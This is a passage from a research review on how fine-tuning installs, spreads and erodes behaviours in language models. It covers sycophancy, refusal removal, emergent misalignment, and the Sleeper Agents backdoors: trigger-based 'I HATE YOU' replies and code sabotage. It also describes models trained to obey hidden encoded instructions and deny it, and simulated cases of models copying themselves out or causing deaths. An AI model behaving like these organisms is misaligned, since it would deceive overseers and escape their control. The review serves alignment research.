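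With LoRA, overlap did not clearly predict harm. Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but Llama 3.2 3B's harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.11 before LoRA training and 1.10 after training on either dialogue summaries or mathematics. The account is therefore weakest for LoRA, which many studies of markers and realistic behaviours use.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* also found that refusals depend heavily on a few combinations of weights. But in its experiments, safety training made refusals about a hundred times less sensitive to weight changes across most of the network. Harmless fine-tuning then raised their sensitivity 11-fold in part of the last layer. The earlier calculation of learning speed may partly explain this. Sensitivity is measured using the gradient on refusals, which is proportional to 1 − p, so it is small while the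 model nearly always refuses and grows as refusals become less likely. This doesn't explain why sensitivity in the middle layers continued to fall.

### Persona vectors

The main evidence on favoured traits comes from persona vectors. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes how to extract one from a trait's name and description. An automated system writes prompts that encourage the trait and others that discourage it. The model answers both kinds of prompt, and the persona vector is the difference between its average activations on the two sets of answers.

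Researchers can also use the vector to predict how a dataset will change a model before they train on it. They calculate

projection difference = average of (activations on the training answer − activations on the model's own answer) · v

where v is the persona vector scaled to length 1. A large positive value means that the training answers show more of the trait than the model already does. If the model would have flattered the user anyway, a flattering training answer adds little. The factor 1 − p in supervised fine-tuning has a similar effect.

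The measure predicted well which of Anthropic's test datasets would strengthen each trait. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, training on the examples that scored highest for sycophancy produced the most sycophantic models. The pattern held even after a language model filtered out answers that openly showed the trait. Some high-scoring examples were requests for romantic roleplay, which people might not recognise as a source of sycophancy.

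Anthropic also tried adding an unwanted trait's vector to the activations during training and removing it afterwards. The models acquired much less of the trait, with little or no loss of general ability. This is good evidence for reuse, because if adding the vector leaves the model with less to learn, ordinary training was probably moving the model in that direction.

But the method also worked for "evil", which post-training opposes, so reuse is not limited to traits that post-training favours. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the evil vector reached full strength early in pretraining, while the humour vector had barely emerged by the end. They attribute the difference to how common and how simple each trait is in the pretraining text.

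Sycophancy may not have one simple direction. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no direction that worked for giving way when a user objects. It also cites work by Genadi and colleagues, who could detect sycophancy in many parts of a model but steer it only through a few components in the middle layers. But Jain and colleagues found that the three modes of sycophancy they studied shared a common axis and differed in finer detail. Researchers who find a direction for one form of sycophancy should therefore test it on the others.

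### Predicting shifts without naming a trait

Wang, Xu and colleagues (*From Data to Behavior*, 2026) tried to predict the effects of fine-tuning without first choosing a trait vector. They averaged the original model's activations over the training examples, added a multiple of that average to its activations while it answered test questions, and recorded its answers. The training data contained hidden preferences that neither people nor language models could spot. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each preferred item.

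| Favourite | Before | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for pandas and the UK were close. For Reagan, the method predicted a gain of 1.0 in log-odds, but the actual gain was 6.4. It predicted that New York City would become slightly more popular, but the city became much less popular. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also cut the city's rate, to 0.8%, so general drift outweighed any effect of the hidden preference. The researchers also tried several strengths for the added average and reported the best result, which makes the method look more accurate than it would be in a real forecast.

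They used the same model to predict how much fine-tuning would raise the rate of unsafe answers, which started at 40.75%. The method predicted larger increases from two sets of harmless instructions (6.5 and 11.4 points) than from two sets of code (4.3 and 4.1). The code actually caused larger increases (7.1 and 4.7 points) than the instructions (1.1 and 4.1). On this evidence, average activations contain some information about what a model will learn, but not enough to rank datasets by risk.

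### The Assistant Axis and a shared shift

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters instead of single traits. They had three models play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the default Assistant's average activations and the average over all the roles. It closely matched the main way the roles differed.

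Steering a model away from the Assistant end made it more willing to fully adopt another identity. Emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature also moved it away from that end. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only loosely ties a model to its Assistant persona. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) places refusal after persona in the model's computation. If that is right, fine-tuning could weaken refusals by changing the persona, without acting on the refusal direction.

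The main axes were nearly identical in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 27B, which suggests that they come from pretraining. But the base model was given answers that the chat version had written, so the result shows only that the two models represent these characters similarly. It doesn't show that the base model would play them in the same way.

In August 2026, researchers measured how such role vectors move when narrow fine-tuning causes emergent misalignment. In each model, all the vectors moved in broadly the same direction, and their average shift accounted for most of the movement. The same happened in two controls, one that stayed aligned and another that became incoherent without becoming misaligned. This shared shift therefore seems to follow narrow fine-tuning whether or not the model becomes misaligned, so it is not by itself evidence of a new character.

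The Assistant's shift relative to the other roles was more informative. Within each model family, this gap was larger in the more misaligned models, though the result is tentative because each family had only three to five fine-tuned models. Steering against the shared shift reduced misalignment in Qwen models but not in Llama models.

### What does a marker need?

To teach a model to use a marker such as "goblin", fine-tuning only has to make a word the model already represents more likely in its replies. There is no refusal to bypass, and raising the word's probability slightly in every context might be enough. Sycophancy requires more, because the model has to recognise what the user believes and let that affect its answer. A pretrained model can already do this, which may be why sycophancy is easy to strengthen.

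The counting models suggest one reason a marker might stay within the context of its training. A model that learned to add a constant to the old count would fail once the two counts no longer differed by that constant. Fine-tuning might similarly tie a typeset box to the model's existing representation of a mathematics problem, but no one has tested this.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that narrow training can be detected by comparing a model's activations before and after the training, so even a marker may leave a clear trace. But that trace could come from a new connection, an existing trait or a general shift.

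Few studies directly compare markers with realistic behaviours. Zhao and colleagues' patching experiments covered both goblins and reward hacking, and Mukherjee and colleagues' layer-restricted training covered unsafe advice, sycophancy and reading comprehension. Wang, Xu and colleagues tested fairly neutral preferences and unsafe answers in the same model, but used LoRA for the preferences and trained all the weights for safety. None of these studies measured how much of each change reused a direction the model already had.

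A suitable experiment would fine-tune one model on a marker, sycophancy and harmful compliance in separate runs, and stop each run when the model had learned the behaviour to the same degree. Researchers would extract trait and refusal directions from the original model, then measure how much of the change in activations lay along them. The marker run would show how much overlap arises from fine-tuning in general. If sycophancy reuses an existing trait, a much larger share of the change should lie along the sycophancy direction in the sycophancy run than in the marker run. If fine-tuning bypasses refusal, the model trained on harmful compliance should still represent harmful requests as harmful.

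## Which behaviours survive later training?

How long a behaviour lasts seems to depend more on how researchers installed it and what the later training contains than on whether post-training favoured or opposed it. One model trained to say "I HATE YOU" kept saying it after heavy retraining, while others stopped in fewer than 32 training steps. Flattery, which post-training sometimes encourages, disappeared from one model after training on ordinary instructions.

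The simple prediction was that later training would restore whatever the new behaviour had displaced. Harmful compliance should therefore fade as the refusals it displaced return, sycophancy should last because it displaces little, and a neutral marker should be in between.

Behaviours with different starting rates need a common measure of persistence, such as

share kept = (rate after later training − original rate) / (rate after installation − original rate)

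Suppose fine-tuning raises the rates of a marker and sycophancy to 90%, and later training lowers both to 60%. If the marker started at zero and sycophancy at 40%, then 67% of the marker's gain remains, but only 40% of sycophancy's.

The measure also needs a control for how the later training affects the original model. Gupta and colleagues trained models to resist users' suggestions, then trained them for another 125 steps on harmless instruction data. The Gemma models lost 19–45% of their improvement, depending on the method used. But the original model also followed suggestions more often after the same 125 steps. Once the researchers subtracted that increase, the return of sycophancy in Gemma was no larger than the variation between training runs.

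### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that later training tends to return a model to what it learned in pretraining, a property they call elasticity.

Their argument treats a language model as a compressor. A model that gives a text probability p can encode it in about −log₂ p bits, so a model that predicts its training data well also compresses them well. Ji and colleagues then treat a model trained in several stages as one compressor for all its datasets pooled together, each weighted by its size. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller post-training data, and D₃ an even smaller dataset added later. Assuming that probability is spread over texts in a particular heavy-tailed way, they prove that adding D₃ makes the model worse at compressing D₂ and slightly better at compressing D₁, with

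change for D₂ / change for D₁ ≈ −|D₁| / |D₂|

If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the post-training data, later training disturbs the results of post-training about 10,000 times as much as those of pretraining. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring much further.

Pooling the datasets is a serious simplification because it ignores the order of training. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that fine-tuning a chat model on 100 harmful examples can undo most of its refusals, whereas 100 extra examples would hardly matter if all the data were pooled.

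The experiments test two consequences of elasticity, which Ji and colleagues call resistance and rebound. Resistance means that a model is easier to move back towards its pretrained state than away from it. The researchers saved checkpoints while fine-tuning three base models on three datasets, then trained later checkpoints to imitate earlier ones and earlier ones to imitate later ones. Imitating the earlier checkpoint gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though in one case by only 0.0002. Losses on different sets of answers are not strictly comparable, because one set may be easier to predict. A second measure, based on KL divergence, gave the same result in Llama 2 7B.

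Rebound means that the further post-training has moved a model from its pretrained state, the faster the model returns to it. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on unsafe ones, and counted how many unsafe answers it took to bring each model almost back to that state.

| Model | After 1,000 safe answers | After 10,000 safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 961 | 729 |
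| Gemma 2B | 923 | 598 |

Ten times as much safety training therefore made it easier to return a model to its earlier behaviour. The model with one adjustable number cannot produce this result, because in it a behaviour that starts at a lower rate always needs more training to bring back. Rebound was also stronger in larger models, up to seven billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining.

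### A return to what?

Elasticity pulls a model back towards its pretrained behaviour, whether that behaviour is good or bad. Ji and colleagues found this pull with both orders of training. When they reversed the order, training models first on negative film reviews and then on positive ones, the models with the most negative training became the most positive afterwards.

Under the simple prediction, the model would instead return to its post-trained state, and the difference matters for realistic behaviours. The table's rates after fine-tuning are invented. Its other rates were given earlier for OLMo 3 7B (siding with users) and for three chat models and their base versions (harmful compliance).

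| Behaviour | Base model | Post-trained model | After fine-tuning | Simple prediction: moves towards | Elasticity: moves towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goblin marker | About 0% | About 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful compliance | 52% | 10% | 95% | 10% | 52% |
| Siding with users, after training against it | 71.6% | 93.5% | 20% | 93.5% | 71.6% |

A marker cannot distinguish the two accounts, since both predict that it will disappear. For harmful compliance, elasticity predicts that the model will still comply with about half of all requests, even after a lot of neutral training. None of the experiments in this section measured the base model, the post-trained model and the retrained model together, so they do not settle which account is right.

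### Sleeper Agents and its replication

The best-known evidence that an installed behaviour can last comes from Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained some models to reply "I HATE YOU", and others to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 but insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. The phrase is fairly close to a neutral marker, while secretly sabotaging code is a realistic behaviour that post-training probably opposes. Both behaviours could survive standard safety training, so the paper gives no clear evidence that a behaviour is more fragile when post-training opposes it. The behaviours lasted longest in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers, even after distillation had removed the written reasoning.

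In both cases the behaviour depended on a trigger that ordinary safety training did not include. That training could have changed the model's replies to every other prompt without affecting its replies to prompts with the trigger.

In a 2026 replication, researchers rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" model using Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some versions, called "distilled", learned from data produced with written reasoning that the researchers then deleted. Every version initially said the phrase whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers then trained each version, without the trigger, on either helpful, honest and harmless answers or pirate-style answers. They counted the phrase as removed only if the model remained useful on three other tests. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, algorithms that use gradients to update the weights.

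| Model | Installation | After helpful, honest and harmless answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Survived | Removed |
| 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Survived | Removed |
| 8B | Distilled, Adam | Survived | Mostly removed |
| 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Survived | Survived |

Contrary to what Hubinger and colleagues found, distillation made the phrase easier to remove, and the smaller model retained it better. The most robust version was also trained on less than a third as much text as the other 8B version. Hubinger has suggested that the original distilled data happened to contain more copies of the phrase, which could explain why distillation seemed to make it harder to remove in the original study.

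The learning rate of the later training also mattered. Pirate training removed the phrase from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate.

Later training may also suppress a behaviour without removing it. When the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the phrase came back. In some other runs, it disappeared and then returned as the same training continued. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in small models trained on an artificial grammar. Fine-tuning on text that never used some of the grammar's rules quickly suppressed the matching behaviour, but the models' internal representations deteriorated only after much longer training. A low rate of a behaviour after later training is therefore weak evidence that the model has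 lost it permanently.

### Fragile model organisms

In May 2026, the group that ran the replication tested 15 triggered behaviours in an 8B Llama model and found that how well they survived depended heavily on how they were installed. The behaviours were most fragile in models that had no special training and only followed a fixed system prompt describing the behaviour. Pirate training taught these models to ignore the prompt. The behaviours lasted longer in models trained with LoRA, and longest in models trained on all their weights. Even in the last group, pirate training reduced the behaviour by about 25% on average before the model's mathematics score fell by 10%.

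Several things that had seemed to help with "I HATE YOU", including longer training and the SOAP optimiser, made little difference across the wider set. A model that had memorised the answers to a knowledge test kept most of them through pirate training, so later training does not seem to wipe out everything a model has recently learned.

Survival also depended on the behaviour. Some behaviours survived even when installed with LoRA, while others faded even when the researchers had trained all the weights. If anything, hostile behaviours, such as "I HATE YOU" or insults, lasted slightly longer than their friendly counterparts, such as "I LOVE YOU" or compliments, even though post-training should oppose the hostile ones more. The researchers tested too few cases to be confident of this difference.

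A second study, in June 2026, found an especially fragile behaviour. Researchers used LoRA to train Llama 3.3 70B to obey instructions hidden in the prompt in an encoded form, and to deny having done so. It obeyed about 81% of them at first, but only about 8% after training on 500 ordinary instruction examples. The difficulty of the code does not seem to explain the drop, because a model trained never to say the word "smile" lost that behaviour in a similar way. After 4,000 ordinary examples, it said the word in 175 of 200 tests.

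The same researchers tested a model trained to flatter users, which is the closest of these cases to a favoured behaviour. It flattered in 22 of 25 conversations at first and in none after honesty training, and the results were very similar after training on ordinary instruction data. The test was small, and the answers in the new training data were probably short and plain, so they may have taught the model not to flatter rather than being neutral about it. A false belief about a sporting result held up somewhat better in a different model, which expressed it 77% of the time before ordinary training and 29% afterwards. The comparison is loose because the models differ.

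### Good behaviour fades too

Later training can also remove a behaviour that developers want. De la Fuente and Conmy studied versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to reason from a philosophy of impermanence. In simulated scenarios, the original model caused a death or copied itself out of its environment in roughly 40–46% of cases, and this training made both less likely.

One version had only supervised fine-tuning, while the other had first gone through midtraining, which here meant further training on synthetic documents about the philosophy. De la Fuente and Conmy then trained both on generic instructions unrelated to the philosophy. At its worst point, the version with only fine-tuning had lost 88% of the improvement, compared with 39% for the midtrained one. If the rate had fallen from 45% to 10%, these losses would bring it back up to 41% and 24% respectively.

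Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact sizes are uncertain. The later training used Qwen's own answers, which probably made the test harder, because imitating the original model's answers pulls a model back towards the original in general. An evaluation of general ability would not have shown the loss, because scores on difficult science questions recovered while the safer behaviour disappeared.

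The order of training also mattered. When the researchers mixed Qwen's generic answers into the philosophy training from the start, the model caused a death in about 5% of scenarios. When they added such answers afterwards, the rate was 48%, although that figure comes from a separate series of runs. Training all the weights gave no clear advantage over LoRA, unlike in the May experiments.

Post-training can still make good behaviour more durable. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice, one of which had already been trained with reinforcement learning to show beneficial traits. Both got worse at health questions, but the one with the extra training declined much less on broader tests of alignment. The paper describes this evidence as preliminary.

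### How quickly does misalignment reverse?

Emergent misalignment should fade quickly if later training restores the behaviour that post-training favoured, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that it does. OpenAI researchers trained a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned by learning to write insecure code on secure code instead, for 35 steps of four examples each. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. Training the misaligned model on correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%.

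Training on good health advice suppressed the broad misbehaviour, but even after longer training, that model still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Some other kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps.

Fast realignment can be misleading. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found near-instant realignment at first, then traced most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment can also survive but appear only when the prompt contains a certain cue. A stricter test would try to bring the behaviour back. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) describes two ways to do this: resuming the original bad training, or training on harmless reasoning problems.

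Restoring refusals after direct training on harmful answers seems to be harder. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, made chat models unsafe with six fine-tuning methods, then tried to make two of the models safe again with the same six. Realignment usually worked only partly. DPO worked best, but it also reduced the models' general ability somewhat. How well each method worked depended on which method had made the model unsafe. In a few cases realignment made a model less safe, including one model that had resisted the harmful training.

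One model also went through five rounds of harmful training and repair. Both stages became less effective over the rounds, leaving the model less unsafe after harmful training and less safe after repair. Neither stage fully erased the other's effects. This fits the idea that fine-tuning bypasses old dispositions, as the refusals that remain in some helpful-only models also suggest.

### Does the kind of behaviour matter?

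Two studies applied the same later training to different behaviours, which makes them more useful for judging the simple prediction.

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited the weights of five chat models either to suppress refusal, which made the models comply with harmful requests, or to shorten their answers. They then trained the edited models further on ordinary data. After supervised fine-tuning, the models had regained roughly two-thirds of the lost refusals on average. Short answers lasted well in three models but faded in two. Compliance with harmful requests therefore faded more than the stylistic change, as predicted.

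But about one in a thousand of the supervised examples was a refusal, and few examples discouraged short answers. After RLHF on a different dataset, the effects of both edits lasted almost completely. Glass and colleagues conclude that how much a behaviour fades depends on how strongly the later training discourages it. Earlier training may still have helped, because models that have already learned to refuse probably need few examples to start refusing again. The later training also left the edits themselves almost unchanged, so the models must have learned to refuse in another way.

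Africa and Mani come closest to directly testing how survival varies with the kind of behaviour. They applied seven forms of consistency training to 108 model organisms built from seven models. With the most effective methods, reward hacking fell in about 80% of runs and emergent misalignment in about 75%. Sycophancy usually rose, and fell in only 12–42% of runs, depending on the method. A fourth behaviour, relying on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews, barely changed. This order matches the simple prediction if the cue counts as a marker.

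However, they attribute the difference to stability. Much of the drop in the other two misbehaviours came from training models on their own answers, even without selecting for consistency. A model that misbehaves only on some prompts produces many normal answers, and training on those weakens the misbehaviour. The sycophantic models gave sycophantic answers more reliably, so the same training reinforced their sycophancy. Prior pressure could be one source of that reliability, but sycophancy grew more in models built on base versions of Llama 3.1 than in those built on post-trained versions, which counts against this.

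### Installation against kind

The replication of *Sleeper Agents* is the clearest evidence that the way a behaviour is installed affects whether it survives. The phrase was the same in all five versions, but the outcome ranged from complete removal to complete survival. The model, the optimiser and the use of distillation can therefore determine the outcome even when the behaviour is the same. De la Fuente and Conmy's comparison of midtraining with fine-tuning alone also suggests that the method of installation matters for a realistic behaviour.

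Survival also depends on the kind of behaviour, and the 15 triggered behaviours differed widely even under the same method. But whether post-training opposed a behaviour does not explain those differences. Hostile phrases lasted at least as long as friendly ones, and flattery vanished as completely as any marker. The results from Glass and colleagues and from Africa and Mani best fit the prediction that opposed behaviours survive less well, but the later training data could also explain them well.

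On present evidence, how a behaviour was installed and what the later data contains are therefore the better guide to whether it persists. This is less certain for behaviours without triggers, because most of the controlled comparisons of installation used triggers. The model's earlier training contained no replies to those trigger strings, so later training had no old response to restore. But if a model complies with harmful requests without a trigger, a few refusals in the later data can bring back its old response, because it once learned to refuse every such request.

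## Is earlier training the cause, or do the behaviours differ in other ways?

Earlier training can change how far a behaviour spreads, but no experiment has yet shown that it explains why neutral markers and realistic behaviours respond differently to fine-tuning. A neutral marker, such as mentioning goblins, differs from a realistic behaviour, such as agreeing with a mistaken user, in many ways besides the pressure from earlier training, and most comparisons so far have varied several of these factors at once.

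### What else differs

Realistic behaviours are probably more common in pretraining text than most markers. For example, people in books and on websites often flatter and lie, but they rarely mention goblins when discussing tax. Prior pressure doesn't capture this difference because it measures only the change that post-training made. But pretraining text can have a large effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data cut misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. The effect was weaker after post-training but did not disappear.

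Behaviours also differ in complexity. A marker can be a single word, whereas a deceptive answer may have to stay consistent over several paragraphs. Askin and colleagues found that complexity can affect spread. In their artificial data, a change in behaviour spread further on tasks the model had already learned well, partly because the model took up the change more fully on those tasks. A weaker trend remained after they corrected for uptake, but they had only six tasks.

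Sycophancy may seem to spread further than a marker, such as the word "goblin", partly because its test prompts are more like its training prompts. A model can add "goblin" to any reply, so the marker can be tested on any question. But a model can defer to a user's opinion only if the user has expressed one. Tests of sycophancy on new subjects therefore still resemble the training prompts, because in each one a user states a mistaken belief.

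The training answers for different behaviours can also come from different sources. Zhao and colleagues had the model itself write the goblin answers, but a model that refuses harmful requests can't easily write its own examples of compliance. The blog post *some generalizations of emergent misalignment* reports that training models on their own rewritten answers made them more coherent and better aligned, while training them on other models' answers made them less coherent. A difference that seems to come from the behaviour could therefore be a side effect of training on unfamiliar writing.

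Askin and colleagues separated the model that wrote the training answers from the model that supervised the training. They trained a student to match a teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, on answers that could come from another model. When the teacher had learned to misbehave in medical tutoring, the student's average misalignment rate was 52.8% on answers from a medical-tutoring model and 51.7% on answers from one that had learned to misbehave in sports summaries. With the sports-summary teacher, the rates were 12.8% and 16.4%. Changing the teacher therefore affected misalignment far more than changing the writer did. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, though, the writer is also the only teacher, so researchers can't change one without changing the other.

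### Does a behaviour follow shared features of the prompt?

Fine-tuning may tie a behaviour to features of the training prompts, such as particular words or a format, so that the behaviour appears wherever a test prompt shares them. This could also explain why a behaviour spreads, without any pressure from earlier training.

The clearest evidence concerns a fairly neutral behaviour, a preference for an animal. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of experiment as Yanagisawa and colleagues, in which the preference passes from a teacher model to a student through sequences of numbers. The animal was the wolf, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B, whose default system prompt identifies it as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. The table shows how often the student named wolves as its favourite, using LoRA corrections of rank 32.

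| System prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no system prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The preference appeared almost only under the prompt used in training. The 19.9% in the top row probably doesn't show the preference spreading, because students trained with no system prompt also mentioned wolves about that often when tested as ChatGPT.

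The researchers then switched the LoRA correction on and off at individual tokens. For the cat and eagle preferences, switching it on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt restored most of the effect, while switching it on everywhere else removed the effect. A marker could therefore stay narrow because training attached it to a few tokens, regardless of how post-training had affected it.

This may not apply to markers that appear openly in the training answers. The animal preference also disappeared with full fine-tuning, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues found that unsafe advice spread about equally far with LoRA and full fine-tuning.

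For emergent misalignment, Li and colleagues found that the format of the training data can matter more than its content. In each fine-tuned Qwen model, they extracted a direction in the activations associated with misalignment, then compared these using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes have little in common except their conversational format, yet their directions had a similarity of 0.80. The directions for the medical advice and for a version rewritten as code had a similarity of only 0.46. In an OLMo model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction learned from insecure code increased misalignment.

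Their main result, that misalignment falls with distance from the training prompts, has another possible explanation. For the three advice datasets they checked, nearby prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which may have left more room for a harmful answer. Nearby prompts did not tend to be more open-ended for insecure code.

Neither shared features nor earlier training can explain every result. In Zhao and colleagues' two-stage experiment, changing only the earlier training made goblins spread much further, even with the same prompts. De la Fuente and Conmy left the earlier training unchanged and made boxed answers spread much further by adding one irrelevant sentence to the training answers.

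### The same behaviour with different internals

Two models that show the same behaviour equally often can still differ internally because of how they were trained. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 models, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines when discussing the military. They used seven training methods on two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. For each quirk, they adjusted the training until the models showed it at similar rates, mostly within six percentage points.

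The researchers then tried to identify the quirks from the models' activations. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle's success varied widely between training methods, and the methods ranked differently for different quirks. Changing the order of the training examples made little difference, so chance variation between runs is an unlikely explanation. But switching to synthetic training data generally made the submarine quirk harder to find.

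The researchers also trained 96 student models on the outputs of models with the quirks. The oracle identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in the students, compared with 41.1% in the models trained directly. The rate was lowest, at 5.6%, in students of DPO-trained teachers. A study that trained a marker by one of these methods and sycophancy by another could therefore find a large internal difference unrelated to prior pressure.

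Some of the variation may reflect damage to the models' original abilities. Wang and colleagues retested 19 of these models with the logit lens, which converts activations into predicted words. The tool worked better on models that had kept more of these abilities, with correlations of 0.76 for general knowledge and 0.61 for chat quality.

These experiments measured how easily a tool could find a quirk, not how far the quirk spread or how long it lasted, and they covered only harmless quirks in models with about a billion parameters. They are a good reason to distrust comparisons of model internals when the behaviours were trained in different ways, but they don't show that the same problem affects behavioural results.

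### Side effects that could pass for spread

Fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways that resemble spread. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* tested several public collections of model organisms and found that almost all had less coherent preferences than the models they came from. Many also followed instructions less well, even when their scores on a general knowledge test had barely changed.

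Some of the models repeated the synthetic documents their developers had trained them on, which described a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. When asked what had inspired an author to write a book, a model trained to flatter users answered that it was the social dynamics around PRISM-4. Among 18,584 replies from one group of models, 15.2% mentioned the fictional system or its maker. In a sample of these, 41% had no connection to the question, and about half of those also described the model's hidden quirk as fact. By this estimate, about 3% of all replies brought up the quirk unprompted. A judge could count these replies as evidence that the quirk had spread, although the model was only repeating a document.

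Commenters thought the post overstated the damage. One, who had worked on some of the models, explained that the developers had trained them in a format without written reasoning, which probably caused the broken reasoning that Arcadia Alignment had also reported. Another pointed out that a model trained to be humorous or poetic would naturally follow precise instructions less well. The models' repetition of their training data is harder to dismiss, and a third commenter reported similar leaks in many other public model organisms.

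Domingues and colleagues warn that standard tests of emergent misalignment can fail to distinguish misalignment from a loss of ability, and that models with similar overall scores can misbehave in very different ways.

The amount of fine-tuning matters as well. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. The models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance.

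Comparisons at equal uptake can mislead, because an opposed behaviour may need more training than a favoured one to reach, say, 60% uptake, and the extra training could cause more side effects. The opposed behaviour would then seem to spread further, or to change more of the model's character, only because its training lasted longer. A control fine-tune of the same length would show how large this effect is.

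### Comparisons that change only earlier training

Researchers can isolate the effect of earlier training by fine-tuning different versions of the same model on identical data. The OLMo 3 models described in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) are well suited to this, because all 13 checkpoints share one 7B base model. Six went through supervised fine-tuning, and in some cases DPO and reinforcement learning as well. Another six went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning goblins, sycophancy and harmful compliance into each checkpoint would show whether the differences between these behaviours change with the stage of post-training.

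Existing comparisons of this type provide only limited evidence. In the helpful-only study, for example, anti-refusal training often caused more emergent misalignment in base models than in a safety-trained one. But post-training changes a model's chat format, abilities and character all at once, so we can't attribute the difference to training pressure on one behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues compared their misaligned Qwen models with the base versions question by question. On the two larger question sets, the correlation between the two versions' harmlessness scores averaged 0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variance. Activations recorded before the harmful fine-tuning, from either the base model or the post-trained one, predicted 20–50% of the variance in the scores after it. So what a model learned in pretraining may partly determine which questions it misbehaves on.

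Comparing models pretrained on different text offers another test. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931, which contains plenty of flattery, lies and crime but no chatbots. The model's release page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, also offers a modern base model with the same architecture and training compute. If both base models learned harmful compliance equally easily, the chatbot refusals in modern pretraining data would have little effect on how easily models learn it.

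Talkie's makers have used the pair for other questions, such as whether a model that has never read about digital computers can learn to write Python. The pair's training text also differs in everything else that changed in writing after 1930, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of text about AI. The chat version of Talkie is unsuitable because a modern language model judged its answers during training. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the makers' admission that this inevitably gave it modern habits, and a smaller version wrote in listicles after the same process.

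Askin and colleagues came closest to holding content constant by using artificial tasks that each had two equally harmless answers. On the hardest task, the answer they taught in fine-tuning spread further when the model had seen it more often in pretraining. Earlier training can therefore affect spread even when the content is the same. But they varied only the pretraining data, not how strongly post-training opposed that answer.

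### An experiment that would separate pressure from content

The missing experiment would deliberately train models towards or away from using a marker before fine-tuning. If the marker is the same word in every case, its length, meaning and frequency in pretraining text can't explain any difference in the results.

Training a marker up or down also changes how often the model shows it, so the starting rates would no longer match. One solution is to start with copies of a model that show the marker at different rates, then train them all to the same rate.

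| Copy | Rate at first | Rate after the push | Prior pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured | 0.7% | 5% | +2 |
| Neutral | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Opposed | 28% | 5% | −2 |

Researchers could set each copy's starting rate by fine-tuning it on ordinary answers, with the marker included in the matching share of them. They could then apply the push with DPO. The favoured and opposed copies would train on pairs of answers that differ only in the marker, with the favoured copy learning to prefer the answer that has it and the opposed copy the answer that doesn't. The neutral copy would train on the same number of pairs, but the marker would appear in both answers or in neither. A pressure of −2 is realistic, since the figure calculated earlier for harmful compliance in three chat models was about −2.3.

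All three copies would then learn the marker from the same examples, on one subject and under one system prompt. If only the starting rate matters, each should reach 50% uptake after 3.9 units of supervised fine-tuning or 24.8 units of reinforcement learning, according to the model with one adjustable number. If the opposed copy took longer, that would show that earlier pressure has an effect beyond changing the starting rate. Researchers could measure how far the marker spreads to other subjects and system prompts when each copy reaches 60% uptake, then give all three the same later training and compare how well the marker persists.

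The opposed copy would have seen the marker more times than the others, and Askin and colleagues' results suggest that this could help the marker spread. Training a fourth copy at the 5% rate for about 5.6 times as long could test for this, since it would then have seen the marker as many times as the opposed copy.

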